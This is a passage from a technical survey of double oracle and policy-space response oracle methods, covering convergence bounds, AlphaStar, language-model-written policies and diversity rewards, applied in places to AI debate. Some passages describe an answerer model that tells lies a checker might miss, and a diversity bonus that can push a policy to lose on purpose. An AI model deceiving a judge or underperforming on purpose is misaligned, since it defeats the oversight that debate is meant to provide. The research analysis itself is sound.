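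The last game starts in one of k states, picked at random. In the first state the players play matching pennies, and in the others the first player always wins by choosing 1. Against a first player who always chooses 1, the second player can win only at matching pennies, so its choices in the other k − 1 states make no difference. This gives 2^(k−1) tied best responses, and in the worst case the algorithm adds them one by one although they gain nothing.

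A natural remedy is to add a response only if it improves a player's payoff by at least α, where α is no larger than the tolerance. The lower bound for the last game then no longer holds, because none of the responses added there would meet this threshold. The rule would also stop the hider from adding tied strings in the guessing game. Zhang and Sandholm find that their other four results still hold, because the responses that keep those runs going improve the payoff by enough. In the bigger-number game, for example, each new number improves on the current payoff by 2. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether the remedy guarantees a polynomial number of rounds for zero-sum game trees.

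### A limit for any method that relies on best responses

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, proved a limit on how far a cleverer way of choosing which mixtures to respond to can help with problems like the bigger-number game. They consider games with N strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. A method can look up the payoff of any pair of strategies or ask for an exact best response to any mixture, and each takes one unit of time. No method, even a randomised one, can reliably approximate the value of every such game to within 1/4 in less than √N time, up to logarithmic factors.

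Their proof uses a puzzle about finding the top of a hill. Each point on the hill is a string of d bits, and two points are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Every point has a height, and there is only one peak. The task is to find out whether the peak's height is odd or even by asking for the heights of individual points. Aldous showed in 1983 that this can take exponentially many questions, and Aaronson later improved the bound to roughly 2^(d/2).

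Hazan and Koren turn this into a game with N = 2^d strategies. Each player names a point, and the higher point wins. If both players name the peak, the payoff is 1/4 if its height is even and 3/4 if it is odd. That payoff is the value of the game, so approximating the value closely enough solves the puzzle.

A best-response oracle helps surprisingly little here. To beat a mixture of points, a player only needs a point higher than all of them. Unless the mixture already includes the peak, one of the neighbours of its highest point is high enough. An oracle that always returns the highest of these neighbours therefore gives an exact best response, but we could learn as much by checking the neighbours of the points we already have.

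The proof counts the distinct strategies that a method submits to its oracles. When double oracle starts with one strategy per player, it submits at most two new ones per round, so a minimum for that count also implies a minimum number of rounds. In the worst case it needs roughly √N rounds, whichever rule selects the mixtures. For N = 10^4,699, that is about 10^2,350 rounds.

Hazan and Koren also give a method that achieves this limit, up to logarithmic factors and the extra computation needed for precision. It samples about √N strategies at random, so that one is likely to be near the end of the climb, then follows best responses from there. In a bigger-number game with a million numbers, the highest of 1,000 random starting numbers is typically about 1,000 below the top. If both players start with the same 1,000 numbers, double oracle needs about 1,000 more rounds instead of several hundred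 thousand. This is a large reduction, but √N is still far too large when the strategies are texts.

*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) later extended the lower bound to online prediction, where a learner has to commit to a prediction rule before seeing each example. An adversary supplies the examples, but can make each one at most 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed base distribution. A learner with a best-fit oracle can need about 1/√σ time, even though the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ. If the base distribution makes N examples equally likely, setting σ to 1/N puts no restriction on the adversary, and the bound is √N again. With σ = 1/10,000, the bound is only about 100.

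Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, compare a learner who knows the full set of possible rules with one who can only ask an oracle for the rule that best fits some data. If the first learner can guarantee at most d mistakes, the second can be forced to make a number proportional to 2^d. They also find that the second learner can avoid this exponential increase if it knows the examples, though not their labels, in advance.

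All these results treat the game as a black box. If the payoffs come from a known circuit, one can also analyse the circuit. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues) describes a randomised algorithm that finds approximately optimal strategies for such games in polynomial time, provided it can call a solver for NP problems. Such a solver is a much stronger tool than a best-response oracle, and no efficient NP solver is known. Computing the exact value is harder still and takes exponential time in the worst case.

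### Game trees and the record in practice

Sequence-form double oracle (Bošanský and colleagues, 2014) and extensive-form double oracle, or XDO (McAleer and colleagues, 2021), are variants of double oracle with better guarantees for games in tree form. According to Zhang and Sandholm, both converge in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game.

In ordinary double oracle, a player mixes complete strategies, picking one at the start and following it to the end. The variants let a player combine parts of different strategies by choosing, at each decision point, among the moves that the known strategies make there. This helps in the game with matching pennies in one of k states, where each player has 2^k strategies but only 2k moves. Any starting strategy already includes k of those moves, so the two players together have 2k left to add. If every round before the last adds at least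 one of them, the run can't last more than about 2k rounds.

This doesn't contradict the result for the bigger-number game. The machine that runs that game has O(k) states, but a game tree has a separate node for every sequence of moves, so the game's tree is exponentially large. The same is true of language games. The tree for a single text of 1,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 leaves, so a bound polynomial in that number is too large to be useful.

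In practice, the worst cases seem to be rare. The robot and sensor problems took between 14 and 47 rounds. Zhang and Sandholm report that runs typically need only tens or hundreds of iterations to reach strong play, even in games with too many states to list. But most of the very large examples used reinforcement learning instead of exact oracles, so nobody could compute the gap at the end, and strong play against the available opponents is weaker evidence than a gap near zero.

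Recent work hasn't closed the gap between theory and practice. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) builds on Online Double Oracle, which updates the players' mixtures gradually while new strategies are added. Online Double Oracle's error after T learning rounds is at most proportional to √(k ln k / T), where k is the size of the larger final population. This bound is useful only if k stays small. Ignoring the constant, an error of 0.1 takes about 46,000 learning rounds if k is 100 and 1.4 billion if k is a million. The paper's own method gives each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start, and a version that discounts older rounds substantially reduced exploitability in experiments with poker and other games. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* says that bounding the number of rounds for games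 in general is challenging, and proves that any rule that uses only the payoffs among known strategies will, on some games, either add every strategy or never converge.

### What would make a language game easy or hard

The number of rounds can be far smaller than the number of texts, because many texts are interchangeable. Suppose each player's strategies fall into m groups, and switching between two strategies in the same group never changes the payoff by more than δ. If both oracles return strategies from groups that are already represented, neither player can gain more than δ, so the gap is at most 2δ. This is the argument from the convergence proof, with an allowance of δ for each player. Any round with a larger gap must therefore add a strategy from a new group, so the run reaches a gap of 2δ within 2m − 1 rounds. A debate with only fifty different ways to mislead the judge, and fifty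 ways to respond, would take at most 99 rounds to reach that gap, even if each could be worded in 10^4,000 ways.

The guessing game shows that even a game with a huge number of groups can be easy to solve approximately. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) identifies a property that separates the guessing game from the bigger-number game. Strategies a₁ to aₘ for one player and b₁ to bₘ for the other form a ladder of length m if, for some threshold θ, the payoff of aᵢ against bⱼ is at least θ + ε whenever i ≤ j and at most θ whenever i > j. The bigger-number game has a ladder as long as its list of numbers, but no ladder in the guessing game is longer than two, however long the strings are.

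Assos and colleagues analyse a version of double oracle in which the players take turns expanding their populations. They bound the number of best-response calls in terms of the longest ladder and a related measure of how complicated the payoffs are. The bound doesn't depend on the number of strategies, so it holds even for some infinite games. But it is exponential in the length of the ladder and in a power of 1/ε, so it explains why some large games are tractable but doesn't give a usable estimate of the number of calls for any of them.

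Neither bound shows how long the ladders in a real debate are. In the debate about counting primes, the number of rounds depends on whether Bob's oracle returns a general rule or a memorised list of rebuttals when both score equally well. There are astronomically many false totals, but Bob can refute them all with one rule, which is to object to the half of the range where the count is wrong. If the oracle returns this rule, one round deals with every false total. But the oracle only has to beat the lies already in Alice's population, and the list does that just as well. If the oracle returns the list, Alice's next false total succeeds, and the players could go through the false totals one at a time. Requiring a minimum improvement doesn't prevent this, because each new rebuttal brings a real gain.

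A true ladder needs an incentive to outdo the opponent by a small margin, and critique length could provide one. Kenton and colleagues saw critiques grow when the judge favoured longer ones. If the judge also distrusted a critique that was much longer than its rival, the best response would be to write slightly more than the opponent, as in the bigger-number game. But with a limit of 150 words, this ladder would have at most about 150 rungs, few enough for double oracle to climb.

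Ladders made of content can be far longer. Suppose two debaters each quote an estimate, and the judge sides with the higher one unless it is implausibly far above the other. An estimate with 40 binary digits takes up only a few words but allows about a trillion rungs. A developer with exact oracles could suspect a ladder if the best bounds stopped improving while the populations kept growing. Adding many varied strategies at once would then probably help more than running further rounds, for the same reason that random sampling helps in Hazan and Koren's method.

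## Policy-space response oracles with reinforcement learning as the oracle

In the robot and checkpoint problems, a program could compute an exact best response. Nobody can do that for StarCraft or for a debate between language models, so developers have to train a response and hope it is good. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced PSRO, which uses trained responses of this kind.

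### Three changes to double oracle

PSRO keeps the double oracle loop but changes three parts. First, the strategies are policies, usually neural networks, and deep reinforcement learning replaces the exact oracle. Second, the payoffs in the restricted game are averages over simulated games, because there is no formula for how well one network does against another. Third, the mixture that the next policy trains against doesn't have to be a Nash equilibrium. It can come from any rule that turns the payoff table into a mixture, and this rule is called the meta-strategy solver.

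Several research communities had already come close to PSRO. Co-evolutionary algorithms evolve two populations and score each member by its results against the other population, but they tend to lose traits that stop being useful and are needed again later. According to the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, Ficici and Pollack's Nash memory, published in the same year as double oracle, dealt with this by storing an equilibrium mixture of the strategies found so far. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games in which the two players have different roles. Researchers in empirical game-theoretic analysis simulated trading and bidding strategies against each other and analysed the resulting payoff tables. In 2009, Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning to train new strategies against the equilibrium of such a table,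 which is essentially PSRO. Their work did not use deep networks, and Lanctot and colleagues note that it ran for only a few rounds.

### The algorithm line by line

PSRO works for any number of players. It goes through these steps:

1. Give each player a starting population, normally one policy that acts at random.
2. Simulate games between every combination of policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
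3. Set each player's meta-strategy to the uniform mixture over its population.
4. For each player, create a new policy and train it for many episodes. At the start of an episode, draw a policy for each opponent from that opponent's meta-strategy. Play the game and update only the new policy.
5. Freeze the new policies and add them to the populations.
6. Simulate the combinations that are missing from the table.
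7. Run the meta-strategy solver on the table to get new meta-strategies, and go back to step 4.

The output is a meta-strategy for each player.

Step 4 turns a problem with several learners into one with a single learner. If two policies learn at the same time, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, and many reinforcement learning algorithms lose their convergence guarantees. PSRO freezes the opponents, so a given move always leads to the same distribution of outcomes, and any single-agent algorithm applies. The learner doesn't observe which opponent it has drawn, but a policy with memory can infer this from the opponent's moves and adapt during the game.

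Without exact best responses, PSRO can't use double oracle's stopping test. In practice it stops after a fixed number of rounds or when training no longer finds an improvement. Lanctot and colleagues ran at most 20 rounds in their poker experiments, and the number of training episodes per round rose from 25,000 to 250,000.

### Four older methods as special cases

If an opponent has K finished policies and one still in training, a meta-strategy is a list of K + 1 probabilities. Several older algorithms correspond to particular lists.

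| Method | Weight on the K finished policies | Weight on the policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reinforcement learning | none | 1 |
| Iterated best response | 1 on the newest, 0 on the rest | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1/K on each | 0 |
| Double oracle (two players) | a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game | 0 |

These methods behave differently in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and have exact best responses. Under iterated best response, they switch to paper, then scissors, then rock, and repeat this cycle forever. Double oracle adds paper, then scissors, and stops with an equal mixture of all three. Under fictitious play, the best response to an equal mixture of rock and paper is paper, which is already in the population. The method can change the weights only by adding copies of old policies, so it approaches the equal mixture of all three slowly. In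 independent learning, both players adjust at the same time, each responding to the other's current play.

Lanctot and colleagues also saw a problem with training against the Nash equilibrium. An exact oracle returns a complete strategy, but a neural network learns only from the situations it encounters. In round 4 of the earlier example with an answerer and a checker, the answerer always told lie D. A network trained as the checker in that round would never see lie B or an honest answer, so it could respond to them arbitrarily. In games with more than two players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, the network may also fit one equilibrium while its opponents play another.

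### Projected replicator dynamics

Their remedy is a solver that gives every policy some weight. It starts from the replicator equation, a model of natural selection in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. For two players with mixtures x and y, and with A as the first player's payoff table, the probability x_k of the first player's policy k changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = x_k [(Ay)_k − xᵀAy].

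Here (Ay)_k is the payoff of policy k against y, and xᵀAy is the first player's average payoff. A policy that does better than average gains probability. But its probability changes at a rate proportional to x_k, so a policy with zero probability stays at zero, however good it has become.

Projected replicator dynamics prevents this by giving every policy a minimum probability of γ/(K + 1), with γ between 0 and 1. The solver takes a small step along the equation and, if any probability falls below the minimum, moves to the nearest mixture in which none does. In round 4, the answerer has three finished policies and one in training, so K + 1 is 4. With γ = 0.4, the checker would then face lie B and honest answers in at least 10% of its training games each. With 20 policies, the minimum is 2% each, or 40% in total.

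The drawback is that the new policy trains partly against opponents that a good player would never choose. In the parallel version of PSRO described below, a γ of 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability in poker, while 0.1 gave the best results against fixed opponents. Other solvers choose the mixture to encourage diversity or to reduce exploitability directly.

### The payoff table and deep cognitive hierarchies

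With K policies for each of n players, the table has K^n entries. For K = 20, that is 400 entries with two players, 8,000 with three and 160,000 with four. Debate has only two players, so the table grows slowly, but each entry takes many debates to estimate. With 20 policies per side, running 1,000 debates for every pair would take 400,000 debates. For payoffs between 0 and 1, an average over 1,000 debates is within about 0.04 of the true value with 95% confidence.

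Training is also slow, because every new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot and colleagues therefore designed a parallel version called deep cognitive hierarchies, named after a model in behavioural economics in which people respond to a mixture of less sophisticated players. The developer picks the number of levels in advance, and all levels train at the same time. Level 0 plays at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of the opponents' policies up to its own level. Every process regularly saves its policy to a shared disk and loads the latest copies of the others.

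Instead of using a payoff table, each process keeps running averages of how well its policies do in sampled games and uses them to adjust its mixture. Total storage grows as n²K² instead of K^n, which is no improvement for two players but a large one for five. The drawback is that the policies train against slightly outdated copies of each other, and the result only approximates PSRO.

### Overfitting to a training partner

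The main experiment measured how badly independent learners overfit to each other. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, and each run produced a pair of policies. They then paired each first player with every second player, including those from other runs. If D is the average total reward of players from the same run and O is the average for players from different runs, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D.

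In laser tag, players see part of a grid from their own position and score a point by hitting the other player twice with a light beam. In gathering, they collect apples. In pathfind, both players get a point once both reach their destinations. The table compares independent learners with ten-level deep cognitive hierarchies, and each loss is calculated from the averages beside it.

| Game | Independent: same run | Different runs | Loss | Hierarchy: same run | Different runs | Loss |
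|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

The losses printed in the paper for the medium map, 62.5% and 8.2%, don't match its averages, but the pattern is the same either way. Independent learners did well with the partner they had trained with but lost up to 72% of the reward with a partner from another run, even though that partner had been trained in the same way. Training against a mixture removed most of this loss. In pathfind, where overfitting was never a problem, it also lowered rewards by about 17% for players from the same run.

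Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the large map the loss was 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten. When Lanctot and colleagues tested the top-level policy without the mixture, the loss rose to 15% on the small map and 27% on the medium one. They take this as evidence that the mixture matters in play as well as in training, but on the large map the top-level policy alone did slightly better than the mixture, with a loss of 12%.

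A model trained to debate against one copy of itself is in the same position as the independent learners. A high win rate against its training partner may be weak evidence of how well it would do against a debater from another training run.

### Results in poker

Leduc poker has only six cards and two rounds of betting, so exact exploitability is easy to compute. Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play, which trains one network to respond to the opponent and another to imitate the average of its own past responses. Both versions of PSRO improved faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. All three are much less precise than counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for small poker games, which goes through the whole game tree on every pass. After 500 passes, that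 method reached an exploitability of 0.064 chips with two players and 0.194 with three.

Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO levelled off because it mixes whole policies at the start of a game, while good poker needs precise mixing at each decision. Extensive-form double oracle later removed this limitation. PSRO and its parallel version won more than neural fictitious self-play against fixed opponents, including random play and a strategy from counterfactual regret minimisation. They had trained against a variety of opponents and could exploit the weak ones. The ranking of the methods by winnings therefore differed from their ranking by exploitability.

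### Barrage Stratego and StarCraft

McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, found that deep cognitive hierarchies rarely converged even in random table games with 60 strategies and exact best responses. Lower levels kept changing slightly after they had stopped improving, and this disturbed every level above them. Pipeline PSRO also trains several policies in parallel, but freezes them in order. The lowest active policy trains against the equilibrium of the frozen ones, and each policy above it gets a head start by training against all the policies below it. When the lowest one stops improving, it joins the frozen population and a new policy starts at the top. With exact best responses, the frozen population is the one double oracle would build, so double oracle's convergence proof still applies.

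On Leduc poker with three parallel workers, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.8 almost twice as fast as a simpler parallel version. This figure is the sum of an ideal opponent's average winnings per hand in each of the two seats. The paper halves it and reports 0.4, which is how many chips per hand that opponent would still win by playing both seats equally often. The ante is one chip.

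The large test was Barrage Stratego, a board game in which each player has eight pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. Its game tree has about 10^50 nodes. After 820,000 episodes, the program won an average of 71% of its games against four existing bots, and at least 65% against each. McAleer and colleagues say that existing Barrage bots couldn't beat even intermediate human players, so the opponents were weak. They also report that each new policy gained less against the population than earlier ones had, but the same pattern would appear if the training budget had become too small to find the exploits.

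AlphaStar was a larger and less orthodox descendant. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve agents that trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. StarCraft players command one of three races, and each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main exploiters trained mostly against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. The league exploiters looked for strategies that beat every player in the league. When an exploiter succeeded or reached its time limit, its policy joined the league and the main agents had to learn to beat it.

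Main agents played 35% of their games against current agents, 50% against past players and the other 15% mainly against opponents that they could no longer beat. This mix of opponents didn't come from a Nash equilibrium. The agents chose past players by a rule that favours difficult ones. If an agent beats a past player with probability w, that player's weight is proportional to (1 − w)^p. With p = 2 and three past players that it beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the agent would play them in 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against past players.

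AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races on the official server, above 99.8% of ranked human players. In smaller experiments with one race and one map, an agent that only played itself was almost as strong as one that also played past versions, with Elo ratings of 1,519 and 1,540. But its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent. Self-play alone had produced a strong agent that forgot how to reliably beat some of its earlier versions. Irving and colleagues feared the same failure in debate.

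The matches were anonymous, so opponents couldn't study the program and return with a strategy against it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that their evaluation doesn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

Reinforcement learning also could not find good strategies unaided. An agent that knows how to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, because using them well takes a long sequence of correct actions that random exploration almost never produces. If the oracle never tries the winning strategy, it can't learn it, whichever opponents it trains against. Vinyals and colleagues therefore started from a policy that imitated 971,000 recorded human games and penalised departures from it. Without any human data, the agent's rating was 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" bot.

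### Language models that write the policies

Language models are trained on text about many games, so they might find strategies that random exploration misses. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes each new policy as a program. The prompt contains the rules, the programming interface and either the source code of the current opponents or a description of how they play. The rest of the loop is the same as in PSRO.

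The oracle had three versions. The simplest prompts a language model for a program once. The second tests the program against the current mixture and, if it loses, prompts for a better one, up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system that has a language model modify many programs in parallel and keeps the ones that score well. Each run lasted 20 rounds.

One test was rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times against 43 bots, most of which have patterns that a good player can detect. The other was 100 hands of Leduc poker against a near-optimal player and two simple ones. In the table, the worst result is the loss to the most successful opponent, and the first three rows show the code-writing oracles.

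| Oracle | Rock-paper-scissors: average win | Worst loss | Leduc: average win | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Repeated attempts, with descriptions | 99.3 | 31.6 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| One attempt, with descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with deep reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

In poker, more search improved results on both measures. In rock-paper-scissors, AlphaEvolve's worst-case advantage is within the noise, since its worst-case result varied by about 20 points between runs. The second version did better on average when it saw source code instead of descriptions, winning 159.8 points with a worst loss of 37.7. Information about the opponents was essential, since a single attempt without it had a worst loss of 614.

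The comparison with ordinary PSRO makes the new method look stronger than it is, because the baseline was poor. A player who throws at random would average near zero and have no pattern to exploit. A regret-minimising program from earlier work won 164.8 on average and lost at most 16.3, which is better than every code-writing version on both measures. The worst losses were also measured against only 43 bots, or three opponents in poker, and an opponent designed to beat the programs could win by more.

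The second version has a weakness as an oracle, because it stops as soon as the new program no longer loses to the current mixture. In a symmetric zero-sum game, any policy in the equilibrium mixture already breaks even against that mixture, so a program that breaks even may add nothing. A best-response oracle would have to keep looking for a program that beats the mixture.

People can read these programs. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 methods for predicting the opponent's next move and relies on those that have recently been right. One of the poker programs estimates how often the opponent folds, so it bluffs constantly against a player who always folds and stops bluffing against one who always calls. A reviewer could look for a dishonest trick in code like this much more easily than in a network's parameters. But Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the approach scales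 to games like StarCraft, where even describing the situation to the model is difficult. A program that could argue a debate would probably have to call a language model, so only a small part of it would be readable.

Other recent work applies the loop outside ordinary games. *COvolve* (2026) pits policies against environments, with language models writing both, and *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses the loop to search for heuristics. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) studies the meta-strategy solver and returns to exact best responses, so that noise from reinforcement learning doesn't obscure which solver is better.

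### Sharing experience and skipping simulation

PSRO's computation goes into training the responses and filling the payoff table, and two papers from 2026 each propose a way to make one of these steps more efficient. PSRO normally plays a separate set of training games for each player. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026), all players follow their current meta-strategies in one shared set of games, and every player's new policy learns from the recorded games.

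The recording may not contain the moves that a best response would make. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which the recorded play covers every situation, the method stayed close to PSRO. In Leduc poker it stalled at a higher exploitability. The best remedy was to have players follow their half-trained new policies instead of their meta-strategies with probability δ = 0.5 while recording. Over 100 rounds of 10,000 episodes each, this came close to PSRO's accuracy with 1 million training episodes, compared with PSRO's 2 million. Going back to separate training in every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap.

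The paper also proves a guarantee, but it is too weak to explain this result. If each response is within ε of the best one against the altered play, the final mixture is an (ε + 2Rδ)-equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. At δ = 0.5 the second term equals R, which is already the most any player could gain by switching strategies. The proof also treats δ, the probability of deviating at each move, as the probability of deviating at any point in the game. Over ten moves with δ = 0.1, the chance of at least one deviation is 65%.

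*Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the number of games needed to fill in the payoff table. In its example, four players each have ten policies after the latest addition. The new policies create 10^4 − 9^4 = 3,439 combinations, and at 1,000 games for each, the table needs 3.439 million games. Training a response typically takes about 10,000 games. With two players, the same calculation gives 19,000 games for the table, about as many as the 20,000 needed to train both responses. The table's share of the games grows every round because each new policy must play every policy the opponent has.

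This method roughly estimates payoffs from the training games. While a new policy trains, the method records its results against each opponent and uses them to adjust the mixture of opponents. It also limits each population to a fixed number of policies (30 worked well in tests) and removes a weak one whenever it adds a new one. To choose which to remove, it finds the equilibrium of the estimated payoff table, groups the policies in its support, and repeats this with the rest until every policy is in a group. It then drops the policy with the least weight in the last group. A low average score alone would be a bad criterion, because a policy that loses to most others may be the only one that beats a dominant strategy.

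PSRO took 2.58 times as long as this method on Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long on the two-player card game Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long on the three-player version. This method also had lower exploitability than the alternatives in both two-player games, though only slightly lower than the best of them in Leduc. The recorded payoffs are inaccurate because the new policy was still improving while the program recorded them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to choose the final mixture.

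Removing policies also invalidates the proof that double oracle terminates, because the proof assumes that populations only grow. If a checker's training set no longer includes an old lie, later checkers may stop looking for it, and an answerer could start telling it again.

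## Choosing which strategy to add next

A new policy that beats the restricted equilibrium may still do little to make the populations more representative of the full game, because the solver computed that equilibrium using only the strategies already in the populations.

### Why exploitability can rise

McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a small game in which a round of double oracle makes the result worse. These payoffs reproduce their figures:

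| Payoff to player 1 | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both players start with strategy 1. Each could gain 1 point by switching to strategy 2, so exploitability is 2. After both add strategy 2, they both play it in the restricted equilibrium, because it beats strategy 1. But strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2 points, so exploitability rises to 4. Both players would have been safer playing strategy 1 two-thirds of the time and strategy 2 the rest, which loses at most 2/3 of a point on average against any opponent and so brings exploitability to 4/3. In a version with nine strategies, the exploitability of the restricted equilibrium rises in every round except the last.

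The populations had improved, although the mixtures that the solver chose from them had become worse. Population exploitability separates the two. It is the lowest exploitability that any mixtures over the populations can reach against full-game opponents:

min over y of [max over x′ of u(x′, y)] − max over x of [min over y′ of u(x, y′)].

Here x and y are mixtures over the two populations, while x′ and y′ can be any strategies in the full game. In the example, population exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3. It never rises as populations grow, because the old mixtures remain available, and it is zero exactly when the populations contain an equilibrium of the full game. Some papers average over the players instead of summing, so their figures are doubled here.

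In the earlier game between an answerer and a checker, exploitability went 1, 4, 1, 4, 0 over the five rounds, while population exploitability was 1 for the first four rounds and then 0. The answerer could always answer honestly, but until the checker had all three checks, some lie escaped the ones it had. Population exploitability avoids the misleading rises and falls, but it can stay flat while a run is making progress.

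### Training against a wider mixture

The least demanding remedy is to regularise the meta-strategy so that the new policy doesn't train only against one exact equilibrium. For example, projected replicator dynamics gives every known policy a minimum weight. Bighashdel and colleagues describe other methods that mix the equilibrium with a uniform distribution or with the training targets of earlier rounds. In a quantal response equilibrium, players sometimes make mistakes, so weaker policies keep some weight. Regularised replicator dynamics moves towards an equilibrium but stops once the players' possible gains within the restricted game fall to a chosen threshold.

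These rules need only the payoff table that PSRO already has, but the developer has to decide how much training to devote to weak opponents. Like the equilibrium, the rules use only payoffs among known policies, so they can't account for policies that haven't been found yet.

### Rewarding new results

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proposed judging a population of policies by the variety of results it can produce. Each policy has a row of payoffs against the known opponents, and the gamescape is the set of rows that mixtures of the policies can produce. The gamescape of rock-paper-scissors is a triangle, and adding a second copy of scissors would not enlarge it.

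The rectified Nash rule trains a successor to each policy in the equilibrium mixture. Each successor trains only against the policies in the mixture that the original beats or ties, so it builds on the original's strengths and ignores its weaknesses. In two games about allocating limited resources, this worked better than training against the whole mixture.

The rule can also stop before it reaches an equilibrium, even with exact best responses, as McAleer and colleagues proved in their work on Pipeline PSRO. Suppose we add to rock-paper-scissors a fourth strategy that wins 0.4 on average against each of the others. The equilibrium is to always play this strategy. Once the population contains rock, paper and scissors, rock's successor trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 against that mixture and the fourth strategy only 0.4, so the oracle returns rock. It likewise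 returns paper and scissors when training their successors, so the population stops growing. Double oracle would respond to all three at once and find the fourth strategy immediately. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) reports that rectified Nash also stopped too early in Kuhn poker, although Balduzzi and colleagues had designed it for symmetric games and Kuhn poker is not symmetric.

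Later methods keep the ordinary training target and add a bonus for diversity. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) measures diversity by a score called expected cardinality. If M is the payoff table, each eigenvalue λ of MMᵀ adds λ/(1 + λ) to the score, so the score is high when the rows differ in many independent ways. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, scores 1.5. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) uses two bonuses. One grows with the distance between the new policy's row of payoffs and the gamescape, and the other grows with the difference between the new policy's behaviour and that of the current equilibrium.

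Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering population exploitability. In their counterexample, player 2 has ordinary rock, paper and scissors. Player 1 has those moves and a strong version of each, which beats the ordinary version.

| Payoff to player 1 | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
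|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose player 1 has found scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and player 2 has found rock and paper. Player 1 can now add either strong scissors or an equal mixture of rock and strong rock. Against rock and paper, strong scissors gets the same results as scissors, so it doesn't enlarge the gamescape. The mixture enlarges it because it scores 0.5 against rock and −1 against paper, a pair of payoffs that no combination of player 1's known policies produces.

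Yet the mixture is useless, since strong rock does at least as well against everything. Strong scissors raises the payoff that player 1 can guarantee from 1/5 to 1/3 and lowers population exploitability from 4/5 to 2/3. It differs from scissors only against an opponent who plays scissors, which player 2 hasn't found yet. Yao and colleagues add that a bonus for unusual payoffs can encourage a policy to lose on purpose.

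### Rewarding new behaviour

Their alternative is to compare policies by what they do. The policy hull is the set of all mixtures of a player's known policies. If σ is the opponent's restricted equilibrium, the new policy π maximises

u(π, σ) + λ × (distance from π to the nearest policy in the hull).

The distance is the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the two policies' choices, averaged over the situations that π reaches. Enlarging the hull can never raise population exploitability. Yao and colleagues also prove that if each new policy maximises this objective exactly, the hull stops growing only when population exploitability is zero. Until then, some best response outside the hull earns both a higher payoff than anything inside it and a positive bonus.

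The version they trained is less thorough than the one in the proof. The proof assumes an opponent who makes every possible move with some probability, so that every difference in behaviour can show up. In the experiments, the opponent was the current restricted equilibrium, which may never lead to the situations where two policies differ. They also compared the new policy with only a sample of the hull, which can make a mixture of existing policies look new.

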